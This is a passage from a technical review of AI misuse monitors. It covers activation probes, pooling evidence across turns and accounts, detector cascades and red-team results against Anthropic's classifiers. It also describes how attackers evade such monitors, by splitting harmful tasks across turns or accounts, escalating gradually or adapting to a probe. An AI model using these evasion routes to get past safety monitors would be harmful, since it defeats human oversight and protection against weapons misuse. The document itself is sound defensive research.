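Here μ is the average of the window scores weighted by p(t). Because p(t) is close to 1 for suspicious windows and close to 0 for clearly harmless ones, the penalty mostly measures how much the scores of suspicious windows differ from one another. Training adds 0.01 times this penalty to the loss, but only for innocent exchanges. Harmful exchanges are excluded because their evidence may appear in separate places, such as a request at the start and a follow-up much later, and smoothing it out could erase a real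 signal.

He and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time. The table gives their results on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as log-space AUROC in percent. This measure puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which gives more weight to low rates.

| Training method | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.35 | 78.93 |
| Softmax-weighted loss with penalty | 68.99 | 79.30 |
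| Eight highest windows | 78.83 | 80.96 |
| Eight highest windows with penalty | 82.15 | 81.68 |

Most of the gain in biology comes from using the eight highest windows. The chemistry results show the same pattern, but the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well lowered the chemistry score to 80.95.

He and colleagues also report that recall at a 1% false-positive rate improved by 35.55%. They probably mean percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the 16.80% gain they report for log-space AUROC is 82.15 minus 65.35. If so, the classifier would catch about 36 more of every 100 harmful exchanges with no increase in false alarms. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%.

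The biology figures average two test sets, and the gain differed between them. One set combines recorded attacks with ordinary WildChat conversations, and the other consists entirely of conversations about biology, some harmful and some not. On Qwen3-8B, another small open model, log-space AUROC rose from 87% to 94% on the first set and, judging from the averages, from about 35% to 67% on the second. The new method therefore helped more when the harmless examples were on the same subject as the harmful ones.

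Google's window rule did much worse than the new method on those biology conversations, with a log-space AUROC of 20% against 68% on Llama. On Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, the window rule scored slightly higher on the set with WildChat conversations. The best rule for million-token prompts about hacking may not be the best for biology exchanges, which averaged about 3,000 tokens in these tests.

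Long expert conversations remain a problem for the new method. Specialists use technical terms throughout a discussion, so many windows can score high for innocent reasons, and requiring several high scores no longer helps. He and colleagues describe the resulting pattern as superficially similar to malicious planning.

### Adding up evidence across turns

A system can pool scores across the turns of a conversation much as a probe pools them across tokens. However, Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average of turn scores can never exceed the highest one. If every turn scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, a user can send 20 such turns without being flagged.

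Averaging can still help when the scores are noisy, provided that the operator sets a new threshold for the average. Suppose n signals each separate harmful from innocent users by the same amount, all have the same standard deviation s, and every pair has a correlation of r within each group. The variance of their average is s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, while the gap between the groups stays the same. The separation therefore grows by this factor:

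gain = √( n / [1 + (n − 1)r] )

Averaging 25 independent signals multiplies the separation between harmful and benign cases by 5. If each pair of signals has a correlation of 0.2, the separation grows by a factor of only 2.1, and no number of signals can raise that factor above 1/√0.2, or about 2.2. If one signal separates the two groups by one standard deviation, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 9%. Averaging 25 such signals raises recall to 99.6% if they are independent and to 40% if the correlation is 0.2. More messages from the same user on the same subject may add little, because their scores tend to be wrong in the same direction.

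A more principled method adds up likelihood ratios. If the turns are independent once the user's intent is known, each turn multiplies the odds of harmful intent by its own ratio. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR(1) + … + log LR(n)

Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, and a malicious user is twice as likely as an innocent one to write each turn. After ten such turns, the odds that the user is malicious have grown 1,024-fold, and the probability is about 51%. Turns more typical of innocent users lower the odds, so a long harmless history can hide a recent change in behavior. The cumulative-sum method from industrial quality control deals with this by adding up the logarithms of the turns' likelihood ratios and resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.

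Treating turns as independent leads a classifier to wrongly flag legitimate experts. Suppose attackers and security professionals both devote 80% of their turns to breaking into computer systems, other users devote 1% of theirs, and professionals make up 1% of innocent users. The chance that an innocent user's turn is about breaking in is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.79%. One such turn has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.0179, or about 45.

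A system that multiplies the ratios reaches about 89,000 after three turns. If 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, it concludes that this user is malicious with a probability of 99%. But nearly all the innocent users who send three such turns in a row are professionals, for whom the second and third turns are no more surprising than the first. The correct calculation compares the chance of all three turns together:

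0.8³ / (0.01 × 0.8³ + 0.99 × 0.01³) ≈ 100

The correct probability stays at about 9% no matter how many such questions the user asks, because attackers and professionals are equally likely to ask them. A system can avoid the mistake by estimating likelihood ratios for whole histories instead of single turns, or by comparing professionals with attackers directly.

A simpler system that flags an account whenever any conversation exceeds the threshold also penalizes frequent users. If each of a professional's conversations has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the account has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once over 100 conversations.

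### Tests on conversations and accounts

Corll tested a rule that starts from the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that match a suspicious pattern. It also adds smaller amounts when the patterns are varied or the scores keep rising, and a large amount when the user repeats nearly the same message. Four matching turns that each score 0.5 give a total of 0.95, above the threshold of 0.7. On 588 attacks and 10,066 innocent conversations, recall was 90.8% and the false-positive rate was 1.20%. Precision was 81.5%, but it would be about 7% if 1 in 1,000 conversations were attacks.

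The test favored the rule because Corll assembled 579 of the attacks from sentences in the same categories that the patterns cover. The effect shows in the choice of 0.45. Raising that number from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8% with almost no extra false alarms, because a large group of artificial attacks had identical scores and crossed the threshold together. Real attacks would vary more. On two other datasets, in which users escalated gradually or relied on social pressure in ordinary language, recall was 0%. The patterns gave those turns scores of zero, so no pooling rule could have detected the attacks from those scores.

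Language models can do better because they can judge what the turns mean together. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In some transcripts, a simulated user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on these split tasks.

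That figure counts a flag raised at any point. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it completed the harmful task, typically a window of about 10 messages. All 17 monitor setups did poorly on this measure for divided tasks. An early flag may interrupt a user before there is any evidence of harm, and a late one can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. Pramod and colleagues also measured recall while allowing false alarms on up to 10% of innocent transcripts, a hundred times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on WildChat.

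A user can also divide a task between separate conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that detectors had much more trouble with the resulting requests than with single disguised ones, and that the requests looked more innocent when the task was split into more pieces. They tested detectors that keep a history for each user, either as a rolling window of recent prompts or as a store of the most suspicious ones. Ordinary requests can push older evidence out of the window but not out of the store. The results were promising, but the users were simulated, and someone who switches accounts starts with an empty history.

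*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pooling evidence from different accounts. An ordinary monitor scores each request, and the system then groups the request with similar ones from other users. If the K highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reviews the group as a whole. He and colleagues use a similar rule, with windows in place of requests.

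In simulated traffic, the system detected cyber attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than monitors that examine one conversation at a time. It also caught more of these attacks at comparable false-positive rates and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. It caught some ordinary attacks on the safeguards too, because testers reused similar wording on different accounts.

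The advantage shrank as the amount of innocent traffic grew. One likely reason is the problem with the maximum described earlier. The highest scores in a larger group will be higher even if everyone in it is innocent. The simulations had 10 or 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, and real traffic probably has far more, so the advantage in practice could be smaller than the reported 30%.

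Account-level evidence can add information that the requests lack. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which cites The New York Times, Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 whose biology work could have been either legitimate or dangerous. One had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify a virus. The users had also hidden their location and obscured the purpose of their work, and Anthropic acted on the requests and the concealment together.

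Hiding one's location is useful evidence because most biologists who ask sensitive questions don't do it, but a legitimate scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable would also have a reason to. Anthropic says it doesn't know what the researchers intended, so nobody can count the case as either a correct detection or a false alarm.

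## Strengthening the intent signal through prompts, layers and training data

No pooling rule can find attacks whose turns all score zero, like some in Corll's tests. To catch them, designers have to change the scores themselves. They can prompt the monitored model to classify a request before a probe reads its internal states, use more of the model's layers, or change the training data.

### Prompting the model before the probe reads it

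In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) put each text into a template that ended by asking GPT-4o whether the text contained, for example, violence. They then trained a linear probe on the model's internal state at the last token, just before it would answer yes or no. This "prompted probe" had a higher AUROC than a probe on the bare text, especially with few training examples. Combining the probe's score with the model's own answer did not substantially outperform the better of the two alone. The method takes a fair amount of compute because the model has to process the whole conversation again inside the template.

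David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, studied a version that needs less computation. The system adds an instruction of about 29 tokens after the user's message, reads the model's internal state at the end of the instruction, and then discards it. The model reuses its existing computation on the message, and the instruction doesn't change its reply.

To find out which part of the instruction matters, David and Fomin compared a "ladder" of suffixes, each adding one ingredient. They used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain attacks or harmful requests, and always tested the probe on a dataset left out of its training. They ranked the malicious prompts in each dataset against one shared pool of innocent prompts. The table shows the average change on Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, compared with using no suffix.

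| Suffix | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | not given |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 |
| Make a two-way decision, in prose | +2.1 | not given |
| Classify the message by grammar | +2.0 | not given |
| Classify the message by length | −1.6 | not given |
| Classify the message as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | −8.4 |
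| Classify the message as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 |

Naming the malicious and benign classes raised AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 3.2 points on Gemma 4 12B but 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, where the probe already averaged 94%. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak. For example, Llama's AUROC on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 81% to 91%.

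The meaningless labels A and B gave almost as high an AUROC as the real labels. But at a 1% false-positive rate, A and B lowered Llama's average recall from 31% with no suffix to 22%, while the real labels raised it to 51%. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, precision at that false-positive rate would be about 3% with no suffix, 2% with A and B, and 5% with the real labels.

AUROC can rise while recall falls because the ROC curves cross. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the highest-scoring 1% of innocent prompts. If a suffix gives a few innocent prompts very high scores, the threshold has to rise above them, and the system then misses every harmful prompt that scores below it. Those few prompts barely affect AUROC. On AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions, the A and B labels raised Llama's AUROC from 98.3% to 98.4% but cut recall from 77.7% to 36.5%.

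David and Fomin warn that recall at this one threshold is noisy, so they rely on the direction of the difference, not its size. The real labels had higher recall than A and B on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma, with a p-value of 0.002 for each model. Even the direction is less certain than that p-value suggests, because all nine comparisons use the same innocent prompts to set the threshold, and a few unusual prompts could push all nine the same way. On Qwen, the two suffixes had nearly the same average recall.

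Part of the benefit also comes from adding any text, since the probe then reads the internal state at a later position. On Gemma, telling the model to read carefully raised recall by 17.3 points, compared with 24.2 for the real labels. Adding any text also helps probes that pool over many tokens, like those used with Gemini. Across four such probes on Llama, the real labels raised AUROC by an average of just under 2 points, and the fact about the ocean raised it by 1.5. David and Fomin do not report recall at low false-positive rates for the pooling probes, so it is unclear whether the suffix would help at the thresholds operators use.

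They also examined why a suffix helps. For each dataset, they found the direction in the model's internal states that leads from innocent prompts to malicious ones. In Gemma, these directions differed widely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. A classification suffix raised the similarity to 0.90, which should help a probe trained on some attacks recognize others. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama gained the most from a suffix even though its directions already transferred well between datasets without one.

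### Following the signal through the layers

Most probes read a single layer, but different layers can carry different evidence. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) measured features linked to harmful content at four layers of a Llama model. Layer 7 responded strongly to requests about drugs and phishing, layer 11 more to disinformation, and layer 15 strongly to malware.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a classifier called HERALD that tracks how the signal changes from layer to layer. For each layer l, training finds a direction v(l) that separates harmful prompts from innocent ones. HERALD then measures how closely the internal state h(l) at the prompt's last token matches that direction:

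p(l) = h(l)·v(l) / ( |h(l)| |v(l)| )

A model with 32 layers therefore gives 32 numbers between −1 and 1. For harmful prompts they tend to rise steadily after the first few layers, while for innocent prompts they stay flat or fluctuate around zero. HERALD summarizes the sequence in seven features:

- the value at the final layer
- the average value
- the total rise from the first layer to the last
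- the curvature, which measures how jagged the sequence is
- the share of steps at which the value increases
- the first layer at which the value passes a set level
- the value at that layer

A network with 288 parameters turns these features into a verdict.

Suppose one prompt gives the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over five layers, and another gives 0, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.4. A probe on the last layer would score them the same. HERALD can distinguish them because the first sequence rises at all four steps and has no curvature, while the second rises at only two and has a curvature of 0.47.

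Mohammad and Bayazıt report the average F1 over the harmful and innocent classes, where F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The table shows how much the extra layers and the seven features added to this score on OLMo2 7B, a small open model. WildJailbreak is a set of prompts designed to get past safeguards.

| Information used | Average F1 on eight benchmarks | F1 on WildJailbreak |
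|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| Values from all layers | 88.4 | 97.1 |
| HERALD's seven features | 89.3 | 98.4 |

Combining layers brings modest gains, since the final layer alone already provides most of the performance. *ForeSight* (2026) found a larger difference when predicting harmful content early, with an F1 of 73.1 for a method that combines layers and 59.9 for the best single-layer probe. ForeSight also selects and compresses the features it uses, so the extra layers may not account for the whole gain.

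HERALD's lead over other safety classifiers on attacks is also smaller than the paper suggests. The paper says HERALD beat all four on WildJailbreak with every model tested, but its own results show this only for OLMo2. With the other three models, HERALD's F1 was between 92.1 and 95.8, below the best competitor's 96.9. WildJailbreak also shares a source with HERALD's training data. On 412 prompts chosen to differ from that data, HERALD with OLMo2 led the best competitor by 0.9 points.

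The shape of the sequence is least useful for subtle harms. On Llama, the value rose at 83% of steps for attacks on safeguards but at 58% for requests involving social stereotypes, which is much closer to the 49% for innocent prompts.

HERALD's false-positive rate averaged 1.1% to 1.4% on seven ordinary benchmarks, depending on the model. It flagged 2.9% to 6.1% of the general instructions in the Alpaca dataset, but no coding tasks or school mathematics problems. These results show that code and mathematics do not trigger false alarms by themselves, but not how often HERALD would flag a security professional or a biologist, whose questions are much closer to an attacker's. One benchmark, XSTest, contains innocent prompts that sound dangerous, but the paper reports only F1 for it, which mixes misses with false alarms.

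Using early layers could make the problem with professionals worse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested an early-layer probe that mostly detected the topic. The probe separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.87, but it separated harmful from innocent prompts with an AUROC of only 0.64. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes on the earliest layers transferred worst to new applications.

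HERALD may have a similar weakness. On Llama, its signal appeared at about layer 7 for attacks on safeguards and layer 14 for direct harmful requests. If disguised intent takes more layers to detect, the signal for attacks should appear later than the signal for direct requests. Perhaps HERALD partly recognizes the style of these attacks, in which case it might also flag innocent fiction or role-play written in the same style.

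Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that HERALD is harder to evade because an attacker would have to fool several features at once, but they did not test attackers who adapt to it. Such attackers can defeat a probe that does well on ordinary harmful prompts. A middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* caught 89 of 100 ordinary harmful prompts but none of 300 adapted to evade the defenses.

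### Training a classifier to state the user's intent

A designer can also train a classifier to describe the user's intent before classifying the request as harmful or not. Ferrao and colleagues did this with AIMS, their dataset of human judgements on difficult prompts. Each of its 1,724 annotations pairs a one-sentence description of the intent with a label.

They tried four training methods. The simplest is to train the model to reproduce the human intent and label. Preference training also shows the model a wrong intent for the same prompt and teaches it to prefer the human one. In distillation, a small model learns from explanations written by a larger one. Reinforcement learning has the model write many answers to each prompt and rewards the better ones, using this formula:

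reward = format × label × length × intent

If the verdict is wrong, the label term is zero, so even a good description of the intent earns nothing. Another language model scores the intent term by comparing the description with the human-written one. In 74 of 100 comparisons sampled from the preference-training data, this model's decision on whether to reject a description matched an expert's.

The table gives the average F1 for the harmful class on five outside benchmarks. All rows use Llama 3.1 8B except distillation, which uses Gemma 3 12B.

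| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.749 |
| Reproducing human intents and labels | 0.792 |
| Preference training, best version | 0.812 |
| Distillation with human intents | 0.822 |
| Reinforcement learning, no intent reward | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning with intent reward | 0.836 |

The best safety classifier from another developer scored 0.809. The figure for preference training is probably too high, because it comes from the training run that did best on validation data out of ten. The ten runs averaged 0.795, barely above the simplest method.

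Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the value of the intent descriptions. Ferrao and colleagues raised Llama's F1 on validation data from 0.668 to 0.750 by training it on intents as well as labels. In a distillation experiment, replacing the dataset's original labels with the new human ones raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding human intents raised it to 0.822, so about half of the total gain came from better labels.

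Ferrao and colleagues do not report false-positive rates. Each F1 score also describes a single setting, so it can't show whether a method improved the ROC curve or moved to a better point on the same curve. The most relevant evidence is an analysis of the simplest model's errors. The model made 205 errors on WildGuardTest, which contains many disguised requests, and 69% of them were misses. It made 252 errors on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations, and 52% of them (about 131) were false alarms.

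Reinforcement learning corrected 71 of those false alarms. In one case, a user had asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. Both models output almost the same description of the intent, but the simpler one classified the request as harmful and the one trained with reinforcement learning classified it as safe. The analysis covers only prompts that the simpler model got wrong, so it leaves out any new false alarms that reinforcement learning caused, and the net change in false alarms is unknown.

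### Adding more harmful examples

Adding harmful examples is a more direct way to raise recall, but it can also make a classifier more likely to flag harmless text. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes this problem in several versions of a small text classifier. Version 1 missed many attempts to manipulate a model into breaking its instructions. For version 1.3, Addagada added 13,827 examples of attacks and other harmful content, but no harmless examples.

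Recall on three test sets of such attacks rose from 47–58% to 79–91%. On WildJailbreak it rose from 84.0% to 96.8%. The false-positive rate on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, also rose from 35.0% to 47.4%, or about 66 more false alarms on 532 innocent prompts.

The main reason is that a classifier also learns how common harmful examples are in its training data. Suppose the data contain H harmful and I innocent examples. A well-fitted classifier learns the following odds that a request x is harmful:

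odds(x) = (H / I) × p(x | harmful) / p(x | innocent)

The fraction on the right is the request's likelihood ratio, and H / I is the learned prior, or the prior odds implied by the training data. Doubling the number of harmful examples of the same kind doubles the odds for every request. A request that scored 40% would then score 57% and cross a 50% threshold, although the evidence about it is unchanged.

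Semalith's prior changed by about this much between its two versions, which used the same 14,865 ordinary innocent examples. Judging by the make-up of the validation data, the number of harmful examples grew from about 13,800 to 27,600, and the rest of the training data was financial questions. Semalith chooses the most likely of 22 labels instead of applying a threshold, but a larger prior for harmful labels still makes it flag more requests.

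Medical researchers have found the same effect in models that predict rare events. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on data adjusted to make the two classes more equal. The adjustment did not improve AUROC and made the models greatly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. Results for other types of model are more mixed. According to a literature summary in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, resampling sometimes improved the apparent ranking of cases, but the models often still predicted too many events.

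### When recalibration can undo the effect

If only the prior odds have changed, an operator can undo the effect by dividing the predicted odds by the same factor. For example, if the number of harmful examples doubles, raising the threshold from 50% to 67% restores every old decision. This removes both the new false alarms and the new correct detections, because the extra examples had, in effect, only lowered the threshold.

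The same correction can adapt a classifier to live traffic. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and innocent examples scores a request at 55%. If only 1 live request in 1,000 is harmful, and live traffic otherwise resembles the training data, the corrected probability is about 0.12%.

Recalibration can't fully undo the effect when the new examples are a different kind of attack. Suppose a designer adds M examples of a new kind, and q(x) is how common request x is among them. The new odds are:

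new odds(x) = odds(x) + (M / I) × q(x) / p(x | innocent)

The added term can't be negative, so an ideal classifier's scores never fall when it gets more harmful examples. At a fixed threshold, its false-positive rate can only rise or stay the same. Scores rise most for requests that resemble the new attacks and are rare among innocent examples. This lets the classifier catch those attacks, but it also raises the scores of innocent requests that look like them. Dividing all the odds by the same number lowers the scores but keeps their order, so the innocent lookalikes still rank higher than they did before the new examples were added.

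Semalith's new data seem to have done more than change the prior. If scores for harmful and innocent prompts followed normal distributions with the same spread, raising version 1.3's threshold until it flagged 35.0% of innocent BeaverTails prompts, as version 1 did, would leave recall on WildJailbreak at about 94%, 10 points higher than in version 1. This estimate is rough because it combines two datasets and assumes a shape for the score distributions. It is also of little use for predicting recall at the much lower false-positive rates that a large chatbot needs.

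Adding innocent examples can cause the opposite problem. In version 1.2, Addagada added about 13,000 innocent conversations, and the classifier missed so many attacks that Addagada abandoned the change.

Class balance does not explain every side effect. Version 1.4 added 19,118 examples, mainly to improve the classifier's coverage of financial topics, and most financial labels do not count as harmful. Yet the classifier flagged 46.3% of the questions in a biology test, up from 41.5%, and 36.0% in a chemistry test, up from 31.9%. Addagada treats these questions as educational and suggests that they share vocabulary with the new examples, some of which concern sanctions and fraud.

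Developers can target an error that affects particular subjects by adding innocent training examples that use the same vocabulary as the harmful ones. Changing the threshold for all requests would not correct such an error. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for SingProbe, an open monitoring system from the Chinese company Ant Group. One model writes harmful prompts and another writes innocent prompts on the same topics, so that the classifier can't rely on the topic alone.

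## Combining detectors and checking flags a second time

If one classifier can't separate harmful requests from innocent ones well enough, an operator can run two and combine their results. The benefit depends on how the operator combines them and how often both classifiers make the same mistakes.

### Three ways to combine two detectors

Suppose two detectors each have 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one detector doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong about the same request.

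If the system flags a request when either detector fires, it misses an attack only when both detectors miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Recall rises to 91%, but the false-positive rate nearly doubles to 1.99%. If the system flags a request only when both fire, recall falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%. The table gives precision when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

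| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 70% | 1% | 7% |
| Either fires | 91% | 1.99% | 4% |
| Both fire | 49% | 0.01% | 83% |

The 83% precision depends heavily on the two detectors being independent. If both react to security vocabulary, the second might flag half of the innocent requests that the first flags. The "both" rule would then have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and its precision would be only 9% at the same recall.

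A third rule averages the two scores and applies one threshold. If each detector is like the one in the million-request example, with mean scores for harmful and innocent requests three standard deviations apart, each has a recall of 75% at a 1% false-positive rate. By the earlier formula for correlated signals, averaging raises recall at that rate to about 97% if the noise in the two scores is independent, but only to about 80% if the noise has a correlation of 0.8.

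With independent noise, averaging also beats the other two rules when all three have the same false-positive rate. If the thresholds are set so that each rule wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests, the "either" rule catches 89% of harmful ones, the "both" rule 92% and the average 97%. For these detectors, adding the scores ranks requests in the same order as multiplying their likelihood ratios, and that order gives the best possible ROC curve. The other rules ignore how far each score is from its threshold.

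Averaging can do worse than the "either" rule when the detectors specialize in different attacks. Suppose a type of attack averages 4 on one detector but 0 on the other, the same as innocent content. At a 1% false-positive rate, averaging catches 69% of these attacks and the "either" rule catches 92%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an "either" rule in the first stage of the company's monitoring. OpenAI runs new topic classifiers that read the model's internal states alongside updated versions of its older ones, and sends content for a closer check if any of them fires.

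### Checking a flag before refusing

A cascade lets a system use a very sensitive detector without refusing everything it flags. Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A first stage that uses little compute and has a low threshold flags 95% of the harmful requests and 10% of the innocent ones. The system escalates the flagged requests to a second classifier that uses more compute. This classifier confirms 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the innocent ones.

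| Requests | Harmful | Innocent | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Escalated | 950 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| Refused | 855 | 999 | 46% |

If the first stage refused requests by itself, it would turn away a tenth of innocent ones. In the cascade, a user whose request is escalated normally notices nothing unless the second stage confirms the flag. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares escalation to passing a request to a manager.

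A cascade is a version of the "both" rule, since the system refuses a request only if both stages flag it. Its error rates are therefore products:

recall = R₁ × R₂

false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂

R₁ and F₁ are the first stage's recall and false-positive rate, and R₂ and F₂ are the second stage's, measured only on escalated requests. R₂ can't be more than 1, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first stage's. In the example, the first stage fails to escalate 50 harmful requests, so even a perfect second stage couldn't catch them. F₂ is usually higher than the second stage's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, because the first stage has already removed the harmless requests that are easiest to recognize.

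An operator can avoid this limit by also checking the requests that the first classifier passes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this with two probes, one for requests that a safety classifier flagged and one for those it passed. Each probe estimates whether the classifier's decision was correct. The paper reports that this brought decisions closer to the operator's policy in all six combinations of classifier and dataset tested. The second check then has to run on all traffic, which takes little compute with a probe but a lot with a large language model.

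The cost of a cascade depends on how much it escalates. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂ and the first escalates a share e of requests, the average cost is:

cost per request = c₁ + e × c₂

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a version for any number of stages. The paper's cascade, which estimates how uncertain a language model is, passed 42.6% of cases beyond its first detector and cost only 28% less than running every detector on every case.

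Cunningham and colleagues saved much more compute by escalating less. In their first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. They then replaced the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5%, which reduces the figure to about 0.055. This matches the roughly eightfold saving they report. Because the second stage now uses nearly all the compute, doubling the escalation rate would about double the total.

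### Combining a probe with a language model

The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, judges the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores, before applying σ:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

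The probe's score determines which exchanges to escalate and also contributes to the final decision, so a very high score can outweigh some uncertainty in the classifier's output.

To find out why the combination worked, Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors ranked the recorded attack attempts used to test the probe. The rankings of the probe and the language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers of different sizes. Combining the two language models reduced successful attacks only modestly, while adding the probe to the larger one reduced them substantially, as we would expect if the probe's errors are more independent of the larger model's.

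The weights for each pair were chosen on the same exchanges used to measure the result, which probably slightly overstates the gain, although equal weights did almost as well. The correlation also covers only attack attempts, so it can't show whether the probe and the classifier wrongly flag the same innocent requests, which matters just as much for precision.

Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges. A figure caption in the paper instead attributes the refusal rates to the first week after deployment, so it is unclear which period they cover.

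Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The testers found one such attack, after 30 hours of work, and none that worked on all eight questions.

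The table compares this system with the three earlier ones. The 95% intervals follow from the counts if the attempts were independent.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per million attempts (95% interval) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
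| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

The two-stage cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but not all of that reduction came from cascading. The updated second-stage classifier would have reduced compute by a factor of three even without a first stage.

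The differences in robustness are much less certain because all four intervals overlap. Anthropic also raised the maximum reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with scoring guides before testing the two cascades. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the comparison may understate how much the later systems improved.

Failing to find an attack that works on all eight questions is also weak evidence that none exists. Testers in the reward program found no such attack on the two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside the program later found one with automated tools and a lot of effort.

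Anthropic has since used the same design for cybersecurity, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. A probe escalates cybersecurity traffic to a language model, and the results from both determine whether the traffic is blocked. The probe seems to detect a topic, as OpenAI's first stage does, whereas the first stage in the earlier paper detected attacks. A topic detector may miss fewer plainly worded attacks, but it also sends security professionals' work to the second stage.

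### What follows from a refusal rate

The 0.05% is a flag rate, so it combines correct refusals with false alarms. In the symbols of the formula for precision:

flag rate = pR + (1 − p)F

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests. The table gives three invented situations that would all produce it.

| Harmful requests in a million | Harmful requests refused | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
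|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.049% | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.041% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 0.010% | 80% |

A flag rate is therefore compatible with almost any precision, but it limits the false-positive rate, F. There can't be more false alarms than flags, so F is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − p. If fewer than 1% of requests are harmful, a flag rate of 0.05% means F is at most 0.0505%.

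Recall also can't exceed the flag rate divided by p, because the system can't catch more harmful requests than it flags. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a system that flagged 0.05% of traffic could catch at most half of the harmful requests.

In its public summary, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. Cunningham and colleagues counted refusals among all queries, so the rate for harmless ones may be lower. The 87% drop is relative to the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system in 2025. Compared with Anthropic's newer version of that design, the first row in the comparison of the four systems, refusals fell by only 32%.

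### Escalating only the uncertain cases

A cascade can send only borderline requests to its second stage. Kramár and colleagues built one with two thresholds for the probe's score. The system passes requests that score at or below the lower threshold and immediately flags those at or above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the rest.

This stops the second stage from clearing the requests that the probe scores highest. Suppose 500 harmful and 300 innocent requests in the million-request cascade above score over the upper threshold. If the second stage performs as before on the rest, the system catches 905 harmful requests instead of 855, but false alarms rise from 999 to 1,296 and precision falls from 46% to 41%. The system still misses the 50 harmful requests below the lower threshold.

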